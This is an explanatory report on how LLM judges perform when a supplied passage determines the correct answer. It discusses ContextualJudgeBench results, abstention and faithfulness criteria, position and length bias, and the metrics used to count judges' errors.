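# How reliable LLM judges are when supplied context determines the correct answer

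## What a judge must do when the context decides the answer

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares the outputs of other language models. Developers use judges to choose between versions of a system during development and to monitor its quality after release. The judge receives a prompt with a question, one or more responses and grading instructions, and returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. Human raters can do the same work, but they are slower and more expensive. Older automatic measures, which count the words a response shares with a reference answer, tell developers little about open-ended replies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of LLM judges. In it, OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58 expert-level human labellers compared chatbot answers to 80 two-turn questions on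 subjects such as writing, mathematics and the humanities. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of votes, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%.

A pairwise judge sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one. A pointwise judge scores a single response, which Zheng and colleagues call single answer grading. Pairwise judging can catch small differences that separate scores miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Either form can include a reference answer, which the judge must treat as correct. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for LLM judges, also covers reward models, which give each response a separate numerical score, usually for use in training.

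Many of the systems that LLM judges now grade answer from documents instead of from memory. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, and the language model writes its answer from them. According to *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), retrieval is used because a model cannot answer questions about events after its training and has difficulty memorising facts that its training text seldom mentioned. Parametric knowledge is what a model has stored in its weights from training. The context is the text supplied with the question, and contextual evaluation is judging a response against that text. This includes judging summaries, where the context is the document to be summarized.

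### How the passage changes the verdict

A judge that grades instruction following compares the response with the request and with its existing knowledge. To grade an email that politely turns down an invitation, it needs only the email and the request. The correct verdict is a function f(q, r) of the request q and the response r. In contextual evaluation, the verdict also depends on the context c, so the function becomes f(q, c, r), and changing c alone can make a correct response wrong.

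*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes factual accuracy with respect to a given document or image from accuracy with respect to the world at large. The same model can score differently on the two, as Claude 4.5 Opus did with 62.1% on answering from documents and 30.6% on recalling facts from memory. Context can also affect ordinary evaluation. Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Contextualized Evaluations* that adding context to underspecified queries could reverse the ranking of two models. The context in that work supplies details missing from the query, whereas in RAG it determines which answers count as correct.

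*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 response pairs for testing judges. In one item, the question is "Was star wars a book or a movie first?" The passage describes *Star Wars: From the Adventures of Luke Skywalker* as the novelization of the 1977 film and gives the book's publication date, November 12, 1976. The judge must choose between "The book was published first" and "Movie first." The book is the correct choice if "first" means first to reach the public, because it was published the year before the film came out. The word "novelization" could mislead a judge, since a novelization usually follows its film, and the author of this one did work from the film's screenplay.

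The table below keeps the question fixed and changes the passage. It also adds a third response, an abstention, in which the system declines to answer because the context lacks the needed information. Only the top row comes from the benchmark, and the others are hypothetical. In the first three rows, the instructions require an answer based only on the context.

| Context | "The book was published first" | "Movie first" | Abstention |
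|---|---|---|---|
| Original passage (novel 1976, film 1977) | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, the answer was available |
| Passage about Star Wars without the dates | Unsupported | Unsupported | Correct |
| Altered passage (film 1977, novel 1978) | Wrong | Correct | Wrong, the answer was available |
| No passage, general knowledge allowed | Correct | Wrong | Unhelpful |

"The book was published first" is true of the real world in all four rows but earns a good grade in only two. In the third row, the right answer is "Movie first", even though it is factually false. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) separates faithfulness from correctness because an answer can be faithful to a retrieved text that is itself mistaken. The bottom row shows that the judge must also work out whether the context is binding. For instance, the judge prompt in *Play Favorites*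 (2025) lets a response draw on the model's own knowledge when the task does not require grounding in the context.

A judge that ignored the passage and relied on memory would give the same verdict on the book-or-movie pair in the first and third rows, so it would be right in exactly one of them, whichever answer about Star Wars it had memorized. If its memory was accurate, a test set containing only true passages would never reveal that it ignored them.

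Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, apply a related design to models that answer questions. They pair each question with a sufficient context and a minimally altered one that lacks the key information, then check whether the model switches from answering to abstaining. Most of the 39 models they tested erred towards answering. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, answered about 33% of the time when it should have abstained, and abstained about 8% of the time when it should have answered. Zhang and colleagues use the term "internal knowledge leakage" for cases where a model gives the true answer although the context does not contain it. A judge that gave "The book was published first" full marks in the second row would reward that leakage.

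### The added steps

The judge must first read the context, which is often the largest addition to its work. In ContextualJudgeBench, the average context is 1,048 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process) and the average response is 107. Since the judge compares two responses, it reads about five times as much context as response text. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), an earlier Google benchmark, has prompts of up to 32,000 tokens.

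The judge must then decide whether the context is sufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context C as sufficient for a question Q if and only if the information in C makes some answer A′ a plausible answer to Q. This definition does not depend on the true answer, so the altered passage that dates the novel to 1978 is sufficient even though it leads to a false answer. Contradictory information makes a context insufficient. If one passage dated the novel to 1976 and another to 1978, with nothing to decide between them, the system should abstain. A context is also insufficient if it lacks a link needed to reach the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a text that gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother does not establish where Bob was born.

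Fairly old models can judge whether the context is sufficient when that is their only task. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 deliberately hard question-and-context pairs by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, classified 93% of them correctly. *The RAT* (2026), a method for evaluating RAG systems, uses a separate prompt for this step. One judge decides whether the documents suffice, and another decides whether the answer addresses the question with correct information from them. A judge comparing two responses in a single pass has to make both decisions together.

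If the context suffices and the responses are substantive, the judge has to trace each claim back to the text. Es and colleagues do this in two stages. A language model first breaks the response into a set S of short statements, then checks each one against the context. The faithfulness score is F = |V| / |S|, where V is the subset of statements that the context supports. For example, the response "The book came out first, in November 1976, and its first print run sold out before the film opened" makes three claims. The two dates in the Star Wars passage support the claims about order and publication. The claim about sales is true, but the dates do not support it, so F = 2/3. In this report's stricter usage, a response is faithful only if the context supports every factual claim in it, which means F = 1.

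The sales claim also shows why the judge has to set its parametric knowledge aside. Even if a judge learned about the print run in training, it must mark the claim as unsupported. This is harder in a knowledge conflict, where the supplied text contradicts what the model has stored. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) presents evidence that judges then tend to favour their own knowledge. Researchers disagree somewhat on how strict the rule should be. Joren and colleagues describe the ideal system as one that answers when the context and the model's parametric knowledge are together enough, while Xu and colleagues require every factual statement to come from the context. If a passage gives the novel's date but not the film's, a model that knows the film's date could answer under the looser ideal but would have to abstain under the stricter rule.

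The judge compares the quality of two answers only after checking that both are faithful to the context and answer the question, whereas ordinary evaluation starts with that comparison. For example, "The book was published first" and "The book was published first, on November 12, 1976, and the film followed in 1977" both pass these checks. The longer answer adds dates that the question didn't ask for, and whether that makes it better or worse depends on the criteria.

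### Why separate scores do not pick a winner

Evaluation tools for RAG commonly score each response on several criteria independently. Es and colleagues pair faithfulness with answer relevance, which measures how directly a response addresses the question and deliberately leaves factual accuracy out. To compute it, a language model writes n questions that the response could be answering. The score is the average similarity between those questions and the real one:

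AR = (1/n) Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

*ragR* (2026), a package for the R programming language, still reports both scores, along with two for the quality of the retrieved passages. The stated reason is that the four scores together help a developer tell whether the retrieval or the model that wrote the answer failed.

That is a good reason to keep the scores apart, but it does not help a developer who must choose one of two responses. Suppose response A scores 1.0 on faithfulness and 0.6 on relevance, while B scores 0.67 and 0.9. A wins narrowly with equal weights, by 0.80 to 0.785, but B wins by 0.81 to 0.76 if relevance gets 60% of the weight. The scores don't show which weighting is right.

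An abstention that only says "I cannot tell from this passage" makes no factual claim about Star Wars, so |S| may be zero and the faithfulness ratio undefined. Answer relevance penalises incomplete answers, so it counts against an abstention even when abstaining was correct.

Xu and colleagues replace the weights with an order of priorities. The judge moves to the next criterion only if the responses tie on the current one:

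1. If one response abstains and the other answers, prefer the abstention when the context is insufficient and the answer when it is sufficient.
2. If both answer, prefer the more faithful response.
3. If they are equally faithful, prefer the more complete one.
4. If they are equally complete, prefer the more concise one.

The second step settles the Star Wars item, because both responses answer the question but the passage supports only one. The fourth step settles the choice between the short and long versions of the correct answer, in favor of the short one. Conciseness comes last so that a response cannot win by leaving out something the user needed. The procedure does not resolve every pair. With the undated passage, "The book was published first" and "Movie first" are equally unsupported, and the later steps give no sensible reason to choose either. The benchmark avoids such cases by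 building pairs in which one response is better on the criterion being tested.

### Whose priorities?

One objection is that this order reflects what some practitioners want, not a fact about quality. A company answering medical questions may prefer no answer to one with an unsupported sentence. Someone brainstorming from notes may accept an unsupported claim to get a fuller answer. Xu and colleagues themselves write that contextual evaluation often depends on practitioners' priorities.

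Other benchmarks order the criteria differently. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* first disqualifies responses that do not fulfil the user's request, then checks whether the rest are grounded in the document. A judge following that order might reject a correct abstention before considering the evidence. The image-question test of Cheng and colleagues gives its two criteria equal priority, counting a response as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none. Which criterion comes first can affect which system looks best. On that test, GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.7% of responses against 58.8%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts more often (67.7% against 59.9%).

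To defend their order, Xu and colleagues checked it against human preferences. They took 411 pairs of summaries that people had scored for factuality, missing information, irrelevant information and, independently, overall quality. The summary with the higher overall score was at least as factual as the other in 94% of pairs, had less missing information in 89% and had less irrelevant information in 74%. Among the 301 pairs with equal factuality, the higher-scoring summary was more complete in 91% and more concise in 79%.

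The figures support placing completeness above conciseness. They are weaker support for placing faithfulness above both, because the 301 pairs that tied on factuality count automatically towards the 94%. In the other 110 pairs, people preferred the more factual summary in roughly 85 (about 77%), so they did not treat factuality as an absolute requirement. The check also doesn't test the first step, because abstentions are rare in summarization.

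A judge can be tested on any rule that its instructions state. Xu and colleagues tell the judge to put faithfulness first, then completeness, then conciseness, and add that a faithful response should decline to answer when the context is insufficient. A judge that picks "Movie first" has therefore failed to apply a rule it was given, which is more than a difference of taste. Many verdicts would also stay the same if the order changed, because the two responses differ mainly on one criterion. The order is best read as a specification. A high score shows that a judge can follow this one, and a team with other priorities needs to test its judge on its own order.

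### How researchers count a judge's errors

Judges sometimes prefer a response because of where it appears in the prompt (position bias). Xu and colleagues therefore run every pair twice, swapping the order of the responses for the second run. For example, a judge given 100 pairs might pick the correct response in both orders for 50 pairs, in only one order for 30, and in neither order for 20.

Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge is correct in both orders. The imagined judge scores 50 / 100 = 50%. Random guessing gives a baseline of ½ × ½ = 25%. The best model that Xu and colleagues tested scored 55.3%.

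Optimistic accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge is correct in at least one order. Here it is (50 + 30) / 100 = 80%. Random guessing gives 75%, so a high figure alone is weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

Consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same response in both orders, right or wrong. Here it is (50 + 20) / 100 = 70%. Random guessing gives 50%, and a judge that always picked the wrong response would score 100%.

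When the judge must always choose, optimistic accuracy equals consistent accuracy plus the share of inconsistent pairs (50% + 30% = 80%). Accuracy in a single run, averaged over the two orders, is halfway between consistent and optimistic accuracy, or 65% in this example. A judge that always chose the first response would have a consistent accuracy of 0%, an optimistic accuracy of 100% and a single-run average of 50%.

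Cohen's kappa serves a different purpose, the comparison of two raters such as a judge and a human. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same proportions of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

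If a human and a judge each mark 90 of 100 responses as faithful and agree on 84, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.11. If each had marked 50 as faithful, the same 84% agreement would give κ = (0.84 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.68. This matters in contextual evaluation because a judge that approves nearly everything will agree with humans most of the time if most responses are faithful.

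*Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of how well judges agree with humans, reports both kappa and the Pearson correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Correlation alone can miss a constant error. If a human scores three responses 1, 2 and 3 and the judge scores them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though they never agree on a score and kappa is below zero.

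## Benchmarks with labelled pairs of responses

A labelled benchmark tests a judge on pairs of responses in which its makers have already marked the better one. Xu and colleagues at Salesforce posted ContextualJudgeBench, a labelled benchmark for contextual evaluation and the source of the Star Wars item, in March 2025. Its 2,000 pairs draw on 1,537 different contexts, mostly from Wikipedia, search results, Stack Exchange and news. Each of its eight subsets tests one of four criteria, which the team ranks in this order: abstention, faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. Five subsets cover question answering and three cover summarization.

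### Three ways to make a pair

Some existing datasets contain several responses to the same context, with human ratings for each. Xu and colleagues took pairs of these responses that differed clearly on one criterion. Where they had no ratings, they asked a language model either to write a response with a particular defect or to edit a good response to introduce one.

| Split | Pairs | Better response | Worse response |
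|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention, answerable question | 250 | Answer from an existing dataset | Generated abstention |
| Abstention, unanswerable question | 250 | Generated abstention | Generated answer |
| Faithfulness, question answering | 250 | Dataset answer, or one with good human ratings | Generated unfaithful answer, or one with poor human ratings |
| Faithfulness, summarization | 250 | Higher human rating | Lower human rating |
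| Completeness, question answering | 250 | Dataset answer, or one with good human ratings | Edited answer with details missing, or one with poor human ratings |
| Completeness, summarization | 251 | Higher human rating | Lower human rating |
| Conciseness, question answering | 255 | Dataset answer, or one with good human ratings | Edited answer with added quotations, or one with poor human ratings |
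| Conciseness, summarization | 244 | Higher human rating | Lower human rating |

One answerable question is how to add a line break to a cell in Excel for Mac. The context lists several keyboard shortcuts that do it, so a judge should reject the generated abstention, whose stated reason is that the context lacks details about macOS and Excel versions. One unanswerable question is how much lower the largest lake in New Hampshire sits than Lake Kanasatka. The context gives no elevation for either lake, so the judge should prefer the abstention to an estimate of 6 feet.

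For the edited completeness pairs, the language model dropped some details and expanded on others, which kept the two answers similar in length. For the edited conciseness pairs, it inserted direct quotations from the context.

Some of the labels are disputable. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025), a study of reward models for RAG, reprints a completeness item that asks which war was taking place in Wonder Woman. According to the context, the 2017 film is set in World War I. The response labelled "better" never mentions that war and discusses the comic book and the television series instead. The other response names World War I, although it also muddles the comic book's dates. A careful judge could reasonably choose the second response and be marked wrong. A few such items do not establish an error rate, but they suggest that even an excellent judge would score somewhat below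 100%.

### Results from early 2025

Xu and colleagues tested 11 models fine-tuned for judging and nine general-purpose models. The table gives consistent accuracy, in percent, for five of them. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. SFRJudge-70B and Skywork-70B are fine-tuned judges. Two of the benchmark's authors also helped to build SFRJudge.

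| Split | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | SFRJudge-70B | GPT-4o | Skywork-70B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention, answerable | 96.0 | 92.0 | 87.6 | 64.0 | 82.4 | 25 |
| Abstention, unanswerable | 48.4 | 52.0 | 32.4 | 52.0 | 11.2 | 25 |
| Faithfulness, question answering | 84.4 | 72.0 | 60.8 | 68.0 | 48.0 | 25 |
| Faithfulness, summarization | 59.2 | 50.4 | 54.8 | 50.8 | 47.6 | 25 |
| Completeness, question answering | 48.4 | 41.2 | 40.8 | 39.6 | 36.8 | 25 |
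| Completeness, summarization | 63.7 | 60.6 | 53.4 | 56.2 | 41.4 | 25 |
| Conciseness, question answering | 15.3 | 20.4 | 44.7 | 12.9 | 21.6 | 25 |
| Conciseness, summarization | 27.0 | 26.2 | 36.1 | 22.5 | 27.9 | 25 |
| Average | 55.3 | 51.9 | 51.4 | 45.8 | 39.6 | 25 |

These scores date from early 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since, but they still show where judges went wrong. o1 had the highest average of the 20 models, at 55.3%, but its scores on individual splits ranged from 15.3% to 96.0%, so the average describes it poorly. On faithfulness, the criterion that matters most to a team trying to catch unsupported answers, o1 scored 84.4% in question answering but only 59.2% in summarization.

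Small differences in the table mean little. For a score p on n pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

±1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 250, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. It is smaller when p is near 0 or 1, at about 2.4 points for o1's 96.0%. For an average over all 2,000 pairs, it is about 2 points. DeepSeek-R1's half-point lead over SFRJudge-70B is therefore not evidence that it is the better judge, but o1's 9.5-point lead over GPT-4o is far too large to be explained by sampling error. The true margins are slightly wider because some pairs share a context. For example, the 244 conciseness pairs for summarization use only 117 documents.

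### Reading the two abstention scores together

o1's 96.0% on answerable questions looks excellent until one considers how a judge could get it. A judge that always preferred an answer to an abstention would score 100% on the answerable split and 0% on the unanswerable one. A judge that always preferred the abstention would score 0% and 100%. Neither would need to read the context, and in both cases the two scores add up to 100.

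The same limit holds for less extreme judges. Suppose that the context has no influence on a judge's verdicts. In either split, it picks the answer in both orders for a share a of the pairs, picks the abstention in both orders for a share b, and switches with the order for the rest. Its two scores are then a and b, and

a + b ≤ 100%

Random guessing gives 25 + 25 = 50. A judge can get a sum well above 100 only by behaving differently on answerable and unanswerable questions.

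| Judge | Answerable | Unanswerable | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.0 | 48.4 | 144.4 |
| GPT-4o | 64.0 | 52.0 | 116.0 |
| Skywork-70B | 82.4 | 11.2 | 93.6 |

The margins of error on these sums are roughly 6 to 9 points. o1 clearly distinguished the two kinds of question, even though it failed to prefer the correct abstention consistently in more than half of the unanswerable pairs. GPT-4o scored 3.6 points higher than o1 on unanswerable questions, a gap within sampling error, but its sum was much lower because it also often failed to prefer good answers. Skywork-70B's scores match those expected from a judge that nearly always favours an answer. They do not prove that it ignored the context entirely, because a judge whose choice often changes with the order of the responses can make some use of the passage and still have a sum below 100. Xu and colleagues suggest that the data used to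 fine-tune judges rarely includes correct abstentions.

A high sum is good evidence of discrimination, but the judge might have relied on something other than the context. The answerable and unanswerable questions come from different datasets. The answers to the answerable questions come from their dataset, while a language model instructed to give specific answers wrote those for the unanswerable ones. Some of the model's answers reveal that the context is insufficient. For example, the response about the New Hampshire lakes states that the elevations are missing from the context before it estimates them, so a judge could spot the problem without looking at the passage.

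### Why conciseness scores fall below chance

On conciseness in question answering, o1 scored 15.3% and GPT-4o 12.9%, while guessing would give 25%. A judge can score below the guessing rate by changing its choice when the responses are reordered or by choosing the worse response in both orders. o1 did the second for at least some pairs, since even in its more favourable order it picked the concise answer only 34.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing in a single order.

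Xu and colleagues point to length bias, a tendency to prefer longer responses even when they are no better. The worse answers in this split average 281 tokens, against 116 for the better ones, so a judge with this bias would tend to choose the wrong answer. In one pair, both responses say the Louvin Brothers wrote "If I Could Only Win Your Love", but the worse one adds a release date, an album title and two chart positions. The gap is smaller in the summarization split, 118 tokens against 77, and o1, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 all did somewhat better there. OffsetBias-8B, a small judge trained to counter such biases, had the highest conciseness score in question answering of all 20 models (46.3%), though its average was only 32.6%.

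Length bias may not be the full explanation. The edited answers are longer because they include added quotations, and a judge told to put faithfulness and completeness first might take these as signs of both. When the prompt named conciseness as the main criterion, o1's score rose from 15.3% to 64.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 20.4% to 82.4%, so these models could often recognise the more concise answer. They had trouble concluding that the two answers were equally faithful and complete, and that conciseness should therefore decide.

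### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also pick the right response on the wrong criterion. In the Louvin Brothers pair, for instance, it might choose the shorter answer because it mistakenly believes that the context doesn't support the chart positions.

Xu and colleagues tested whether six judges that explain their verdicts reached correct verdicts for the right reasons. For every correct verdict, they gave GPT-4o the judge's explanation, its choice and the criterion that should have decided the pair, and asked whether the judge had used that criterion as its main reason. Verified consistent accuracy counts a pair only if the judge was correct in both orders and passed this check. It averaged about 20% across the six judges, compared with about 40% for consistent accuracy without the check. The judges usually gave the right reasons for verdicts on abstention and faithfulness,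 but did so much less often for completeness and conciseness.

The result is plausible, but it depends on one language model's assessment of another's explanation. The model doing the checking, GPT-4o, scored only 45.8% on the benchmark. Checking an explanation was easier than judging a pair, but GPT-4o's prompt contained neither the context nor the two responses, so it could check which criterion the explanation invoked but not whether the explanation was true. A judge that wrote "Response A is more faithful" and invented the supporting evidence could pass. GPT-4o might also reject a sound explanation because of unexpected wording. Xu and colleagues report no comparison of GPT-4o's decisions with human ones, so the 20 points are best treated as a rough estimate. Even human checkers would face the problem that a written explanation may not describe how the model actually reached its verdict.

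### Why pointwise methods have a different chance level

Xu and colleagues also ran two methods that score each response separately, then chose the response with the higher score from each pair. The methods were Ragas, the set of automatic scores from Es and colleagues, and MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model that estimates whether a document supports a claim.

These methods score each response separately, so swapping the order cannot change the result. If the scores were random, the better response would win in both orders half the time, so the chance level is 50%, compared with 25% for a pairwise judge.

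On faithfulness in summarization, MiniCheck scored 70.4% and o1 scored 59.2%. One way to put them on a common scale is to measure how much of the distance between guessing and perfection each has covered:

(score − chance) / (100 − chance)

This gives (70.4 − 50) / 50 = 41% for MiniCheck and (59.2 − 25) / 75 = 46% for o1, which reverses their ranking. The formula is crude, because judges' errors are not all random guesses. A developer who wants the same correct verdict whichever response comes first would still get it more often from MiniCheck. But the different baselines weaken Xu and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the raw scores, that judges tend to lag behind specialised evaluators.

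The 50% baseline is also appropriate only if ties are rare and a single score determines which response is judged better. On the completeness splits, completeness counted only when Ragas rated the two responses as equally faithful, which partly explains its scores of 22.4% and 23.1%.

The same caution applies to reward models, which also score responses one at a time. Coman and colleagues ran four general-purpose reward models on the benchmark and found averages from 50.1% to 59.7%. The best of them covers 19% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, compared with 40% for o1, even though its average is higher than o1's 55.3%. Llama-3.1-Skywork-v0.2, with 8 billion parameters, scored 92.8% on answerable questions and 8.0% on unanswerable ones. The two scores add up to 100.8, almost exactly the total that a model that ignored the context would get.

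### Can a judge succeed without the passage?

In the Star Wars item, the faithful response is also the true one, so a judge with an accurate memory could pick it without reading the passage.

Other items might well lead a judge that relies on memory to prefer the worse response instead. One question in the unanswerable split asks what mTOR stands for and supplies a passage about a hormone that never mentions it. The worse response says "mechanistic Target of Rapamycin", which is correct. When Coman and colleagues tried the item, the 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model preferred that response. Some of the worse responses in the faithfulness pairs are probably correct too, because the prompt for generating unfaithful answers allowed them to answer the question correctly.

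Xu and colleagues do not report how many pairs belong to each type, although the mix can greatly affect a judge's score. Suppose memory favoured the better response in 60% of pairs, favoured the worse one in 10% and gave no help in the other 30%. A pointwise judge that never used the context would then score 75%, which is the 60% plus half of the 30%. These proportions are invented, but they show that a judge can get a respectable score without evaluating responses against the context.

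Xu and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to run the same judge again without the passages. The closest available evidence comes from Coman and colleagues, who trained four reward models on examples with passages and four matching models on examples without them. Scores in the table are percentages of pairs, except the sums.

| Result on ContextualJudgeBench | Trained with passages | Trained without passages | Guessing |
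|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70.0 to 75.2 | 52.3 to 56.9 | 50 |
| Faithfulness, question answering | 82.8 to 87.2 | 56.4 to 74.0 | 50 |
| Sum of the two abstention scores | 159.2 to 174.8 | 87.2 to 108.0 | 100 |

The abstention result is reassuring. The four models trained without passages had sums close to 100, so any clues in the wording of the responses were not enough for them. The faithfulness result is less reassuring, because two of these models still scored above 72% and may have relied on stored knowledge or differences in style. The experiment cannot settle the matter, because it changed how the models were trained and which example pairs they learned from, and did not compare one finished judge with and without the passage.

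Coman and colleagues did make that comparison on another benchmark, *RAG-RewardBench* (2024), which contains 1,485 pairs for testing reward models and includes scenarios with appropriate abstention and conflicting documents. Deleting all the retrieved text lowered the accuracy of four general-purpose reward models by only 3 to 5 points, which shows why the control is needed. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, for example, went from 74.1% to 70.0%. On the conflict scenario, it scored 78.8% with the documents and 78.3% without them.

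Coman and colleagues conclude that the benchmark may measure general preferences among responses more than grounding in the documents. They have some stake in this conclusion, since their own models did worse on the benchmark than the general-purpose ones. But the small drop was in models that other teams built, and it shows that a model can do fairly well on these pairs without the documents that are supposed to determine the better response. Whether the same is true of ContextualJudgeBench, and for which splits, remains open.

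### Scores from 2026

More recently, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) tested small open-weight models on 373 pairs from ContextualJudgeBench. The models had 0.5 to 9 billion parameters and scored between 54.3% and 62.0% before any extra training. Guessing gives 50% here because the method is pointwise. Further training raised the best model to 72.7%.

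These scores cannot be set beside the 2025 table. Apart from the different chance level and the smaller set of pairs, most of the models did not act as judges in the ordinary sense. They wrote no verdict. Franzone and colleagues instead calculated how probable each model found the two responses, given the question and context, and counted the more probable response as its choice:

s(r) = Σ log p(rₜ | prompt, earlier tokens of r)

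Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so each extra token tends to lower the score. If a model gave every token a log-probability of −1, a response of 116 tokens would score −116 and one of 281 tokens would score −281, so the shorter response would win regardless of content. Before further training, the models accordingly scored 79% to 92% on conciseness in question answering, compared with 15.3% for o1. Both results reflect length, since these models favoured shorter responses and o1 favoured longer ones. On completeness in question answering, the models scored only 24% to 40%, which Franzone and colleagues attribute to the same preference for short responses.

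The same models were still weak on unanswerable questions, scoring 20% to 36%, compared with 74% to 93% on answerable ones. Each of these splits has only about 50 pairs in the test set, so individual scores are uncertain by up to 14 points, but the gap appeared in every model. Results for models of this size don't show how the leading models of 2026 would perform.

Franzone and colleagues also built a legal benchmark, LegalRewardBench, from 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question is paired with six contexts. Three contain the passage that supports the answer, along with nine distracting passages, and the other three contain only distracting passages. Unlike ContextualJudgeBench, LegalRewardBench uses the same questions for its answerable and unanswerable cases, so a difference between the two scores cannot come from the choice of questions. Before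 further training, the two models tested, Gemma 2-2B and Ministral-8B, scored 61.8% and 59.3%, again with a chance level of 50%.

In the unanswerable pairs, the correct abstentions originally averaged 12 tokens and the wrong answers 104, so a model could score well on length alone. The team rewrote responses to even out the lengths and switched to the average log-probability per token. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, assigned the labels. When three other models repeated the labelling, 91.7% of the pairs kept the same winner and only 1.2% reversed. Agreement on faithfulness was much weaker. The four models gave the same faithfulness label 84% of the time on average, but most responses were fully supported, and multi-rater kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38. No legal experts checked the labels, so the benchmark partly measures agreement with other LLM judges.

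*LRBench and Judge-R1* (2026) describes a much larger collection, with over 100,000 labelled instances from medicine, law and academic reviewing. The labels mark violations of six principles, including groundedness and factual consistency. The judges in that study struggled to find subtle reasoning errors in long texts.

### Benchmarks without a deciding context

Most benchmarks for judges, including the well-known *JudgeBench*, supply no passage that determines the answer. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), JudgeBench contains 350 difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, labelled by objective correctness instead of human taste. Like ContextualJudgeBench, it tests each pair in both orders. RewardBench 2 asks the judge to pick the best of four responses, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 25%.

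Nandakishore (2026) ran several models on both benchmarks in *CLM-as-a-Judge*. Accuracy is in percent, and the JudgeBench scores do not require a correct verdict in both response orders.

| Model | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B (reward model) | 76.4 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3-32B (general-purpose model) | 61.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B (general-purpose model) | 61.1 | 67.5 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 |

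On these tests, a judge's own knowledge and skill can only help. The judge can check a mathematical answer by solving the problem, and no document in the prompt changes which answer is correct. In contextual evaluation, the same knowledge may lead the judge to reward a true but unsupported claim, as in the mTOR item. A high score on JudgeBench or RewardBench 2 is therefore weak evidence about contextual judging. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that scored 8.0% on unanswerable questions is from an earlier generation than the one in the table, so the table does not show whether the newer model has the same fault.

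GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing on much of JudgeBench, according to the survey, even though those pairs involve no retrieved passage. Its 45.8% on ContextualJudgeBench therefore does not show that context caused the difficulty. Comparing the two scores does not isolate the effect of context either, because the benchmarks use different questions, kinds of error and ways of choosing hard pairs. Measuring that effect requires an experiment that holds the question and responses fixed and changes only the supplied text.

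## Tests of consistency, response order and length

The order of two responses in a prompt does not affect their quality, so if a judge's choice changes when they are swapped, at least one of its two verdicts is wrong. Researchers can detect this error by swapping the responses, without knowing which is better. Zheng and colleagues ran this test on early LLM judges in 2023 and found that most favoured the response shown first.

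### How the order-swap test works

The judge sees every pair of responses twice, and the response labelled A in the first run becomes B in the second. A judge that answers "A" and then "B" has picked the same response twice, while one that gives the same letter both times has chosen by position.

If the tester also knows the correct response, every pair has one of four outcomes:

- C: the judge picks the correct response in both orders.
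- F: it picks the first response in both orders, so it is right once.
- S: it picks the second response in both orders, so it is right once.
- W: it picks the wrong response in both orders.

The four shares add up to 1. C is the consistent accuracy, and the optimistic accuracy is O = C + F + S. The other measures follow from these two:

- Order-dependent verdicts: F + S = O − C
- Stable errors: W = 1 − O
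- Consistency: C + W = C + 1 − O
- Mean accuracy in a single run: ½[(C + F) + (C + S)] = (C + O) / 2

These equations hold only if the judge cannot declare a tie.

The table applies them to two judges that Xu and colleagues tested on ContextualJudgeBench. Figures are percentages of pairs.

| Measure | o1 | OffsetBias-8B | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent accuracy, C | 55.3 | 32.6 | 25 |
| Optimistic accuracy, O | 68.3 | 73.1 | 75 |
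| Order-dependent verdicts | 13.0 | 40.5 | 50 |
| Stable errors | 31.7 | 26.9 | 25 |
| Consistency | 87.0 | 59.5 | 50 |
| Mean single-run accuracy | 61.8 | 52.9 | 50 |

o1 fell short on 44.7% of pairs, and in about seven out of ten of those it chose the wrong response both times. OffsetBias-8B fell short on 67.4%, mostly because its choice changed with the order. In a single run, it was right only slightly more often than a coin toss.

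Xu and colleagues conclude from the optimistic scores that judges' errors are not consistent, which fairly describes OffsetBias-8B but not o1. They also suggest that fine-tuning may raise the upper bound on a judge's performance, since OffsetBias-8B has the higher optimistic accuracy. But a judge can raise that score simply by changing its answer more often.

### Which position do judges favour?

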